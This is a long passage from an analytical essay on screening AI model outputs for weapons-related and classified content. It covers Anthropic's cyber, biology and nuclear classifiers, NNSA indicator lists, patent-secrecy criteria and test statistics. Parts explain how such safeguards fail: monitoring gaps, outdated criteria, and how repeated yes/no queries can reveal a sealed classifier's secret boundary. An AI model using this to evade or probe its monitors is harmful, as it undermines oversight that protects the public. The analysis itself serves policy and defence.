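AI companies face the same choice when they decide what their models may answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests. In the model's September 2026 system card, Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors, and that the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses. The classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

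A safety margin is a band of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and that widening the band causes more false alarms but gives more confidence that the classifiers will catch dangerous requests. In the example of 10,000 outputs, a safety margin means flagging group 2 as well as group 1.

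The margin appears to catch what Anthropic wants it to. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in the company's own test, although such a test can include only the kinds of harm its designers thought of. They also blocked more purely defensive work than Opus 5's did. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which tried an earlier version of Fable, found that it flagged routine security work that would be no use to an attacker.

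A needless block takes no reviewer time at Anthropic, because the classifiers decide automatically. The user is usually only modestly inconvenienced, since on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A wide margin is therefore less of a burden than in a two-stage screen, where each false alarm takes a specialist's time.

The margin was wider in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of blocks by about 85% in testing. If nearly all the removed blocks were needless, as Anthropic implies, at most about 15% of the original blocks were justified. Students and doctors benefit most from the change. Fable 5 still hands questions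 on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists can't yet use it for research.

### Biological research that Anthropic could not classify

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have served medicine or weapons. The company banned the accounts it found. It does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries partly because it could be wrong about them.

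In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about a mosquito-borne virus. The research could have contributed to a vaccine or made the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon. Anthropic chose caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

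This applies the threshold rule with a large M, and outsiders largely agreed with the result. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. His description goes well beyond Anthropic's finding, which left the scientists' intentions open.

Anthropic had two advantages over a nuclear screener. The scientists had disguised their location to get around the company's ban on users in certain regions, so it could close several accounts for that without deciding what the research was for. It could also look at who was asking, over weeks of messages, while a screener may have only a single answer to judge.

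A user's institution alone was a poor sign of harmful work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking everyone at those institutions would mostly have stopped harmless work.

Blocking also moved some of the work elsewhere. The virus researchers used Claude through someone else's platform. Its operator was back within days of the ban and began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. In another case, the classifiers left a researcher with only Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic counts this as a success because those models gave him much less help.

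Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both permit the benefits and prevent the harm in such cases, and that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting could spare legitimate biologists many false alarms. It would help less with nuclear secrets, because a company can't authorize even a trustworthy customer to receive Restricted Data.

### How much over-flagging to accept

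The main argument for accepting over-flagging is that its mistakes are easier to undo than those of under-flagging. A reviewer can dismiss a needless flag in minutes, and a company can narrow a safety margin that proves too wide, as Anthropic did in August, but nobody can take back a secret that a user has already read. A company therefore has good reason to start with broad criteria and narrow them later when it is unsure how dangerous its new model is.

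Critics can reply that over-flagging does real harm, even if the harm is spread across many people. A delayed vaccine project won't appear in a safety report. A specialist who spends the week reviewing homework answers can't use that time to test the model directly, as NNSA's staff did with Claude, and direct testing may be a better use of someone who knows the classified information. Users who are blocked too often may also switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

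The case for caution is stronger when a classifier makes the decision and the user still gets a decent answer from another model than when a cleared reader must review every flag. It fails once there are more flags than those readers can review and nobody has ranked the queue. If cleared readers can review 300 outputs, the company should send them all of group 1 and 100 random outputs from group 2, and record the remaining 1,700 as unread. If 17 probable misses among the unread outputs are too many, the company needs more cleared readers or a way to tell the outputs in group 2 apart, which only someone with the reference knowledge could provide.

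## Flag criteria written by cleared experts

A cleared expert can give a screener a flag criterion, which is a written rule about features she can see for herself. The rule can help her sort the 1,800 outputs in group 2 without the expert telling her a secret outright.

Ship paint shows what such a rule can add. During the Second World War, the US Navy had a copper-based paint that let its ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. Before that, they had to dock about every six months. A Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that nobody could analyze a barrel of the paint and reproduce it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application would reveal the whole recipe, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). A screener looking for weapons secrets would probably pass a paint formula unless the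 Navy had put marine paint on her list.

### How a secret becomes a rule

Experts start by reading real outputs and looking for features that the sensitive ones share and the harmless ones lack. Suppose one sensitive output gives the true number of night guards at the storage site, 19. The most accurate rule would name that number, which would make the rule as secret as the number. Someone trained to apply the classification guide has to check the draft rule, and the experts rewrite it until they may lawfully give it to screeners without a clearance.

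The screener knows from open sources that the number is between 10 and 20, so a model could make ten wrong guesses in that range.

| Rule | What a reader can infer | Wrong guesses it flags |
|---|---|---|
| "Flag 19 guards" | The number itself | None |
| "Flag 15 guards or more" | The number is probably between 15 and 20 | 5 of 10 |
| "Flag any number of guards" | The number is secret | 10 of 10 |
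| "Flag anything about site security" | Something about site security is secret | 10 of 10, plus answers about fences and cameras |

Each rule in the table is safer to share than the one above it but sends the reviewer more harmless outputs. The Defense Department similarly made two versions of its list of militarily critical technologies. The Secret edition of 1986 ran to about 500 pages and the public one to about 100, according to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991).

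The experts then train the screeners on invented examples, because they can't show real ones. If screeners and experts mark the same practice outputs, their disagreements can reveal unclear wording in the rules. During actual screening, the screener notes which rule each flagged output matched, so the reviewer can see which rules lead to flags on sensitive outputs rather than harmless ones such as homework. He revises the list using those results and any sensitive outputs he finds in random samples that the screeners missed.

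### What a good criterion adds

Suppose the experts write a criterion that matches 100 of the 1,800 outputs in group 2, and those 100 include 15 of the group's 18 sensitive outputs. The screener now flags these 100 as well as the 200 in group 1. The table compares this criterion with a vaguer one that matches 1,000 outputs. The last column assumes, as before, that the reviewer has time for 300 outputs and starts with those most likely to be sensitive.

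| What she flags from group 2 | Total flags | Detection rate | Precision | Sensitive outputs he reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 50% | 10% | 20 |
| 100 outputs, 15 of them sensitive | 300 | 87.5% | 11.7% | 35 |
| 1,000 outputs, 17 of them sensitive | 1,200 | 92.5% | 3.1% | About 22 |
| All 1,800, 18 of them sensitive | 2,000 | 95% | 1.9% | About 21 |

The precise criterion raises both detection and precision, which careful reading alone could not do. An output that matches the criterion has a 15% chance of being sensitive, compared with 10% for the alarming outputs in group 1, so the reviewer should read it first.

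The vague criterion has the better detection rate in theory, but it is almost useless to a reviewer with limited time because, after reading group 1, he can read only a tenth of the outputs that match it. Even the precise criterion misses five sensitive outputs, three in group 2 and two in group 3.

A criterion that finds 15 of 18 is an optimistic assumption. Three government programs give some idea of how such rules work in practice.

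### Patent secrecy screening

The US Patent and Trademark Office has used criteria of this kind for decades. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even if the government neither owns it nor paid for it. Every patent application goes through a screening phase (Locke, *The Invention Secrecy Act*, 2019). Examiners consult the Patent Security Category Review List, which covers technologies that parts of the Department of Defense have asked to review (Department of Defense, *DoD Patent Security Review Process*, 2010).

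If an application matches the list, the office refers it to the interested agencies. If their specialists decide it should be secret, the office has to issue the order. In 1980 the House committee described the office's role in invention secrecy as serving the agencies.

The threshold for referring a patent application is lower than the threshold for recommending secrecy. According to *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), the office refers an application if disclosure "might be detrimental" to national security, while an agency recommends secrecy if disclosure "would be detrimental." An examiner can therefore refer an application on weak suspicion.

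Patent examiners are an imperfect example of uncleared screening, because in 1991 the list was classified Confidential and about 50 of the examiners who used it held clearances. But an examiner doesn't learn what the Navy considers important about paint by getting a clearance, so she still needs the list.

The only edition the public can read in full is the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List* (1971), now declassified. It names broad kinds of invention and the agencies that want to see each one. Some entries have exclusions to limit needless referrals. For instance, the Navy asked for periscopes but not optics as such, and another entry excludes traffic detectors.

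The list still covers a lot of ordinary technology, including batteries and titanium alloys (Maune, *Patent Secrecy Orders*, 2012) and inflatable boats (Nestor, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, law review note, 2026).

The rule is even broader for nuclear inventions, where secrecy matters most. The patent office screens these by topic, referring every application related to atomic energy to the Department of Energy. This is presumably workable because few people try to patent such inventions.

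### How many patents become secret

The Federation of American Scientists (2013) reported 139 new secrecy orders for fiscal year 2013. Later figures come from its *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's counts.

| Fiscal year | New secrecy orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders in effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 139 | 21 | 5,445 |
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
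| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, writes in *Your patent sucks* that 6,543 secrecy orders are in effect and that private inventors received 18 new ones in fiscal 2025. None of his clients has received one in his more than 25 years of practice.

The third column is the better guide to the screening, because patent office examiners check only applications from outside the government for secrets. When a government agency owns an invention, it requests the secrecy order itself. The jump to 356 orders in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how examiners screen, since none of those orders were imposed on a private inventor.

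The Indiana Lawyer's *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret* reports 95 secrecy orders in 2015, one for every 6,628 applications, which implies that the patent office received about 630,000 applications that year. No official count of referrals appears to be public. Schulz's *Government Secrecy Orders on Patents Keep Lid on Inventions* reported in 2013 that officials examine tens of thousands of applications by hand each year and refer them to agencies. If that means at least 10,000 referrals, the 21 orders on private inventors in 2013 imply a precision of at most about 0.2%.

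The wiki article *Invention Secrecy Act* gives a much higher figure, suggesting that 5% to 10% of the applications the military reviewed in about 1997 became secret. Most of the difference may be because the military also reviews its own applications, which are far more likely to be secret.

If Schulz's figure is roughly right, the patent list resembles the vague criterion in the example. The system can work despite that because it has many reviewers. DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*, a page from the Pentagon office that manages the reviews, describes a web-based system that distributes applications among the armed services and defense agencies.

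None of these numbers gives a detection rate. When examiners miss a sensitive invention, the office eventually publishes the patent, and an agency that noticed would have good reason to keep quiet. The zero for private inventors in 2024 could mean that none of them filed anything sensitive or that examiners missed every sensitive application.

The patent office gets feedback that AI companies lack. Agencies send their recommendations back to the office, so it can learn which referrals led to secrecy. The inventor can learn even more, because USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a chapter of the office's manual, tells applicants to contact the sponsoring agency for help identifying sensitive content. The government can risk giving this help because an inventor who publishes despite a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison. An AI screener is under no such order, so a reviewer has less freedom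 to explain a flag to her.

### Training archive reviewers

A 1998 law required the Department of Energy and the National Archives to write a plan for keeping nuclear secrets out of newly opened files. Reviewers at other agencies had to read records page by page unless a collection was very unlikely to contain such secrets. The department trained them to recognize possible Restricted Data and send it to specialists who could decide whether it was. It has credited this training with reducing errors.

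The falling counts in some of DOE's reports don't support the claim. The report with the lowest error rate, from 2006, covered records that agencies had opened between 1996 and 1998, before the training existed. A fair test has to sort errors by when the agency reviewed the document, not by when DOE found the mistake.

The twelfth report allows a rough version of that test. Among records already open to the public, DOE found about 380 wrongly released documents per million pages. Among newly declassified records checked before release, it found about 55 per million. The second rate is about a seventh of the first, which fits DOE's claim.

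But most of the older documents came from one Army collection, and without it the older rate falls to about 120 per million pages, only about twice the newer one. DOE also chose the older records partly because it expected to find problems in them. The plan changed the review method as well as the training. A reviewer who has to read every page will catch secrets she would have missed by sampling a box, even if the training taught her nothing.

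The training probably helped, but the evidence can't show by how much. DOE could have found out by giving the same boxes to trained and untrained reviewers and comparing what each group missed.

Similar training would probably help an AI company less, because the archive reviewers held clearances and an instructor could lawfully show them classified examples. The reviewers also had clues that a model's output lacks, such as a document's date and the office that wrote it.

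### The NNSA indicator list

The closest case to AI screening is the list of nuclear risk indicators that NNSA gave Anthropic. Anthropic says NNSA's year of testing Claude informed the list. NNSA wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to use it, which in practice means controlled but unclassified. People without clearances may read the list, but Anthropic has not published it. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier that now checks some of Claude's conversations.

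NNSA's experts knew the classified information and had also seen how a language model responds when pressed, which few people who write screening rules have done. They then helped test the result on invented prompts, which let an expert mark an answer right or wrong without commenting on a real document.

The list is meant to separate worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. A cleared reviewer instead checks how close an answer comes to a secret, which is only loosely related to the conversation's subject and purpose.

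In the example, the indicators may only help separate group 1 from group 2 more accurately, or they may identify the 100 outputs in group 2 that matter. Outsiders can't tell which, because nobody has published the indicators or any comparison of their results with cleared reviewers' verdicts on real outputs.

### What a precise rule gives away

Any criterion that helps a screener would also help a spy who stole it. Someone who knows only the open literature would give each output in group 2 a 1% chance of being sensitive. The precise criterion raises that chance to 15% for the outputs that match it and lowers it to about 0.2% for the rest. A spy who has the criterion can make the same adjustment. A criterion that left the chance at 1% in both cases would reveal nothing, but it wouldn't help the screener either.

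Flag criteria can work because the screener only has to know where to look, while the spy wants the fact itself. "Flag any number of guards" helps the screener a good deal but still leaves the spy with 11 possible numbers.

Knowing where to look still has some value to an adversary, which is why DOE withheld the reading list from the Nth Country Experiment.

DOE's "no comment" policy is also an obstacle. It bars insiders from pointing out secrets in open publications, and an expert who privately gave a company a precise flagging rule would be doing something very similar. The department must approve the expert's list of criteria, and its reviewers have strong reason to ask for vaguer wording.

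### How the government confirmed the Progressive article

The Progressive case of 1979 is the best-known example of the government confirming a text by reacting to it. The magazine sent DOE the manuscript of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb and asked the department to check its accuracy. Morland had no clearance and could not be sure he was right, and he would have stayed unsure if DOE had declined to comment.

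DOE replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it without the sensitive parts. When the magazine refused, the government sought an injunction. Its witnesses had to argue that publication would be dangerous, which was hard to do without implying that Morland had got something important right.

Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to Senator John Glenn that spring. They argued that the government had in effect acknowledged that Morland's account was substantially correct, which nobody could have established from public sources. By the time the magazine published the article that November, after the government dropped the case, readers had good reason to believe it.

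The government had plausible reasons for its choice at the time. Saying nothing would have let the article appear at once, and officials had some reason to think they would win. But a cleared reviewer who asks a company to delete one paragraph of an output creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

Flag criteria written in advance largely avoid revealing to screeners which answers are close to classified information. If a rule flags any stated number of guards, a flag on a particular answer confirms only that the answer gives such a number. Experts can still reveal sensitive details when they revise the criteria. If a reviewer finds a missed answer on Monday and a new rule about barges arrives on Tuesday, the screener can guess what the reviewer found.

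The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Security and Policy Review* page shows how easily an update to review criteria can reveal what is newly sensitive. The laboratory updated its list of topics that can send a document to higher review and highlighted the new items in orange. The highlighting helps its scientists, but it would also show an outsider which topics had recently become a concern. An agency that supplies criteria to AI companies would do better to revise them on fixed dates and change several rules at once.

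### Broad categories

The simplest protection is to write rules so broad that they reveal little. The U.S. Space Force's *Triggers for Potential Elevation of Security and Review Cases*, which is public, lists directed energy, cyber warfare and two kinds of fighter jet. It also lists animal testing, probably because the subject is politically sensitive. Readers can't be sure why any one entry is on the list, so the others reveal slightly less.

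Rules this broad work when texts go to higher review only occasionally. A language model can produce thousands of answers about a listed topic in a day, so a company that used such a list would again be flagging everything in groups 1 and 2.

### Decoy entries

Experts can also hide the real rule among false ones. Suppose they add three decoy rules to the precise criterion, and each decoy matches another 100 outputs in group 2. The screener then flags 600 outputs instead of 300. If the decoys are convincing, a spy who steals the list has a one-in-four chance of picking the real rule.

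The decoy rules need not burden the reviewer, because he knows which ones they are. If the screener records the rule that each output matched, the reviewer can set aside the 300 decoy flags and review the rest. The extra work falls on the screener. Decoys would do more harm if the company also blocked every answer that matched a rule, since three-quarters of the answers blocked in group 2 would be blocked only because they matched a decoy.

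Decoys also limit what the reviewer can report. If he told the company how many flags he had confirmed under each rule, the decoys would stand out for having almost none. He can safely give only a total for the whole list, so the company can't tell which rules work. The experts also have to keep the decoys through every revision, and a physicist may recognize any that make no technical sense. It is not public whether any agency uses decoys this way.

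### Restricted circulation

The government can instead write a fairly precise rule and let few people see it, as it has mostly done with the patent list. The Department of Defense's *Patent Security Category Review List* (2009) is marked For Official Use Only, a lower level of protection than the Confidential marking on the 1971 edition. When the Federation of American Scientists requested a copy, the department released the 22 group headings and blacked out the entries beneath them.

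A list of indicators is more likely to leak when more people can read it. If each reader has a 1% chance per year of losing a copy or passing it on, a list with 10 readers has about a 10% chance of leaking within a year, and a list with 100 readers has about a 63% chance. Anthropic plans to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies can build similar safeguards with NNSA. Better screening at more companies would be valuable, but if they all used the same indicators, many more people would have to keep them secret.

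Secret criteria are also hard to criticize. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the public can't know the actual scope of invention secrecy because the government has not released its current criteria. Nestor objects that private inventors get no useful warning of what might trigger an order. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Schulz that the criteria for secrecy orders should be public. This argument is strong for patents, because an inventor can lose years of business under an order. It is weaker for an AI company's internal screening, where a wrong flag usually takes up only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but it applies again if the company uses the same rules to block its customers.

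A company could reasonably combine these protections. The larger group of contract workers who check a model's text would get only broad categories and would send what they flagged to a few vetted employees. Those employees would apply the precise rules and pass a smaller set to the cleared reviewer. This would add another step at which a screener could miss something, but few people would see the precise list and the reviewer would not be overwhelmed.

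### Pathways the authors did not foresee

Experts can write rules only for dangers they have thought of. They know the barge route that no open source mentions, so they can add a rule about unusual ways of moving waste. If a model works out a method that is new to the government as well, no one could have written a rule for it, and the screener would have no rule that says to send the output to the cleared reviewer.

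The 1971 patent list includes a catch-all meant to cover this gap. As Nestor quotes it, the entry covers any weapons system with components that would "bring about a unique result." But an examiner can't recognize a unique result unless she knows what existing weapons do, and much of that is secret. She could refer every weapon or rely on her own judgment, but the list was supposed to make both unnecessary.

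Lists also go out of date. By 1991, the patent office's 24-page list had received only five pages of revisions in twenty years. The 2009 edition has the same 22 headings as the amended 1971 edition, although the entries beneath them may have changed. It still names the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished in the 1970s, with a 1994 note to substitute the Department of Energy. Old rules can also remain in place after the need for secrecy has passed. The Navy later developed another paint that kept hulls free of barnacles and advertised it for commercial licensing.

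Language models change much faster than patents. Anthropic has released many stronger models since NNSA's year of testing, and neither organization has said whether NNSA has revised the indicators.

An outdated criterion can make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose the next model also produces 40 sensitive outputs in the same three groups, but the criterion now catches only 6 of the 18 in group 2. The reviewer confirms 26 of 300 flags, down from 35, because the detection rate has fallen from 87.5% to 65%. He would also confirm about 26 if a safer model produced only 30 sensitive outputs and the screening worked as well as before. To tell the two cases apart, he has to read a random sample of the outputs that the criteria did not flag.

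## Automated classifiers that apply the criteria for the screener

A screener who applies a long list of criteria to a thousand outputs will get tired and miss some matches. A classifier can apply the same list to every output in seconds, and the screener doesn't have to recognize anything. Fewer people also need to see the criteria, because the screener needs only the flags.

A classifier that applies the criteria for the screener can be criteria-based or sealed. A criteria-based classifier runs on the company's own computers and uses only what cleared experts were able to release. Anthropic and NNSA built one of this type. A sealed classifier runs inside a secure government system, learns from classified examples and sends back only a yes or no. Nobody appears to have publicly described a sealed classifier for AI outputs, but biologists and archivists have built systems that resemble parts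 of one.

### From indicators to a working classifier

After NNSA tested Claude for a year and shared its list of indicators, Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a program that labels conversations as they happen.

The two organizations then had to check the classifier without showing each other what they were protecting. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, each labeled concerning or harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes based on their comments and repeated the cycle.

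In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning test items and flagged no harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The two kinds of error in these figures are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction explaining that the other 5.2% were harmful conversations that the classifier labeled harmless, not the reverse.

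### What the test numbers imply

Anthropic did not publish how many test items were concerning, but its percentages are enough to work out the share, q. The classifier made no mistakes on harmless items, so all its errors were misses. It missed 5.2% of the concerning items, and its errors made up 3.8% of the whole test:

0.052 × q = 0.038, so q ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the test items were therefore concerning. A program that labeled every item concerning would have been 73% accurate, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well the classifier would do on ordinary conversations, nearly all of which are harmless.

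According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 test prompts. If there were about 300, about 80 were harmless. (The percentages fit whole numbers if there were, for example, 316 items, with 12 misses among 231 concerning ones.)

Finding no false alarms among 80 items is compatible with a classifier that wrongly flags up to about 3.7% of harmless conversations. If the classifier wrongly flags a share r of them, the chance of seeing no false alarms in the test is (1 − r)⁸⁰, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 3.7%.

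Very few real conversations are concerning, so at a false-positive rate of 3.7%, false alarms would far outnumber true ones. If users had 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them were concerning, the classifier would raise about 3,700 false alarms and at most 100 true ones.

| True false-alarm rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
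| 0% | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 3,696 | 2.5% |

The published test can't be used to distinguish between these rows. Anthropic suggested that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 80 items are too few to establish that. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless items without a false alarm. That would be easy with generated prompts, but they would also have to resemble what real users write.

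The detection rate is less uncertain. The test included about 230 concerning items, so the true rate for conversations like those in the test is probably between 91% and 97%. It could be lower if Anthropic calculated the final score on the same prompts it had used to adjust the classifier, because a classifier usually does better on examples it was tuned on. Anthropic has not said whether it kept separate prompts for the final test.

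### Why synthetic prompts cannot test closeness to a secret

NNSA's check is valuable evidence that the classifier applies the indicators as NNSA meant them. The test could not include the cases needed to show whether the classifier can also detect outputs that approach classified facts.

One of the two descriptions of the storage site has 12 guards, and the other has the true and secret number, 19. A test of closeness would include both and label only the second sensitive. But Anthropic's staff wrote and read the test items, so correct labels would have told them the number. Any set of items that NNSA could lawfully check with Anthropic had to have labels that made sense without the reference knowledge.

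The labels also recorded whether a conversation was harmful, not how close its answers came to a secret. A classifier with a perfect score would flag a conversation in which a would-be bomb maker received nonsense, but it might miss a secret in an answer to a student with innocent motives.

A criteria-based classifier therefore has the same limitation as the uncleared screener. It applies NNSA's indicators more consistently than a person would, but if those indicators don't separate the sensitive outputs in group 2 (on the topic, looks routine) from the harmless ones, more computing power won't enable the classifier to do so.

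### How the classifier performed on real conversations

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic and found that real conversations were more complicated than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. These false alarms show that a test from one month may not predict how the same classifier will perform the next, because the subjects people discuss can change.

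Anthropic corrected the mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. As a group, they were plainly about current events. Grouping could also help with answers that are sensitive only in combination, since one review might cover both the number of gates and the number of guards at each gate. However, the second step covers only flagged conversations, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover misses. It might also add misses, if one serious conversation ended up in a batch of fifty about the news.

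The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who were running routine tests and didn't know it was switched on. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the testers didn't write their prompts with the classifier in mind. But the prompts were deliberately concerning, so they were probably easier to catch than most. Anthropic has not published how many such prompts the classifier missed, so readers can't calculate a detection rate.

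Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project security theater. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier serves no purpose if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

Khlaaf's argument is strong for facts that exist only in classified files. A model that has never seen the guard roster can produce the right number only by luck or inference. But the argument holds only if secrets stay in the files, and some have turned up unlabeled in open archives and online. It also doesn't cover secrets that come from combining public facts, as in the *Progressive* case. She could still be right that Claude had little to leak in 2025, but only NNSA could say whether she is.

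### Conversations that no classifier reads

A classifier can flag only the text that a company runs it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contract workers and others give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a list of what the classifiers would have caught.

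Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written there. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says that finding it makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

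A similar search for nuclear secrets would be less reassuring. Sonnet searched the human side of the conversations, which makes sense when looking for people with bad intentions but would be a poor way to find a classified fact in the answer to an innocent question. The staff also seem to have read only transcripts that Sonnet had flagged, so the search has no measured detection rate either.

Anthropic has not said whether the nuclear classifier ran on these platforms. Even on ordinary traffic, it was designed to monitor only a percentage of conversations. If it monitored 20% of conversations, for example, and detected 95% of the concerning ones among them, it would catch 19% of all concerning conversations.

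### Updates and use by other companies

Anthropic has published no further test results for the nuclear classifier since August 2025. It listed the classifier among its past projects with DOE when it joined the Genesis Mission, a DOE program to use AI in science. In March 2026, Salem reported on DOE's review of its contracts with Anthropic. That review would not have switched off the classifier, because Anthropic runs it.

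According to its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, Anthropic still assesses nuclear and radiological threats under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's AI safety law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not for nuclear ones. This may explain why recent system cards, which follow that policy, have no nuclear heading.

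No other developer appears to have announced using the classifier. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it, and Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes shared work on nuclear threats and safeguards but names no company that has adopted the tool. This is weak evidence that no other company has, because the Forum releases material from the workstream only after expert review for hazards, and a company might prefer not to disclose what it monitors.

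Another company could copy the software in an afternoon, but most of the work would be testing it on that company's own conversations, because its users write differently and its model fails in different ways. NNSA would have to supply staff to check the labels.

### A classifier that contains the secrets

A sealed classifier would learn from classified examples, so it could treat 12 guards and 19 guards differently, which a criteria-based classifier can't do. The company would send outputs to a secure system, and the classifier would return a verdict on each.

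The government already has much of the necessary equipment. NNSA (2025) announced that the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, which runs OpenAI's reasoning models, had moved to a classified network. The agency has since authorized its first cloud environment for secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. These systems serve the government's own research, but they show that a modern language model can run where the reference knowledge is kept.

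According to NIST (2026), CAISI's agreements with AI developers also allow evaluators from across government to take part in tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. Neither NIST nor Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) mentions a standing service that checks outputs one by one.

### Whether the classifier itself becomes classified

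A sealed classifier would almost certainly have to stay sealed, because a model trained on secrets may be able to restate them, and under US rules a document that restates classified information in new words is also classified. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one training document.

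Zhang and Henderson apply the "born secret" doctrine to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If anyone with the weights can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, all the weights may be secret, or perhaps only the part that holds the information. If filters can keep the model from outputting that information, perhaps only its outputs are secret. That reading favors models whose weights stay on the developer's servers, because nobody can take back weights already on the internet.

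Training data is harder to extract from a classifier that answers only yes or no than from a chatbot. But someone who stole the weights could study them directly. An agency would have little reason to take that risk, so it would probably classify the weights at the same level as the most highly classified document used in training. The company would then never hold the classifier, and couldn't inspect it to find out why it had flagged an output.

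### How repeated queries reveal the boundary

Even if the weights never leave the secure system, the company still receives the classifier's answers. Each yes or no reveals something about the classified facts, and a company can submit thousands of queries a day.

If the classifier says yes only to the exact number of night guards, someone who knows that it is between 10 and 20 needs at most 10 attempts. But a classifier that judges closeness should also say yes to near misses, and this gives the number away sooner. Suppose it says yes to any number within 2 of the real one:

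| Number submitted | Answer | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | No | 15 to 20 |
| 17 | Yes | 15 to 19 |
| 15 | No | 18 or 19 |
| 16 | No | 19 |

Four answers are enough. In general, k yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities, so ten answers could pick out one number from about a thousand. A secret that takes many pages to explain is much harder to extract this way, because the asker has to write something close to it before getting a useful yes.

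This could happen without the company intending it. If the company trained its own filter on the answers, the filter would learn the same boundary on ordinary computers and might then be classified too.

An agency could limit the number of queries, refuse batches of nearly identical texts and vet the people who submit queries. It could also make some answers wrong at random, but someone could average out the errors by submitting the same claim in many different wordings. Reporting only the total number of sensitive outputs in each batch can also reveal individual answers. If the total for a batch of 100 rises from 3 to 4 when the company replaces one output, the new output must be sensitive.

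The safest arrangement is for the classifier to send its verdicts to the cleared reviewer, not the company. The company would upload every test output, the classifier would pick out the suspicious ones, and the reviewer would read those. He could send back only the limited feedback he may already give on a screener's flags. Without the verdicts, the company couldn't block a live conversation, but it doesn't need to when testing a model before release.

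Suppose the classifier catches 36 of the 40 sensitive outputs in the 10,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The reviewer then gets about 136 outputs, which is within his limit of 300. The flagged outputs would exceed that limit if the false-alarm rate rose above about 2.7%. No published result shows that a classifier could reach these figures on nuclear outputs.

### SecureDNA's hidden list

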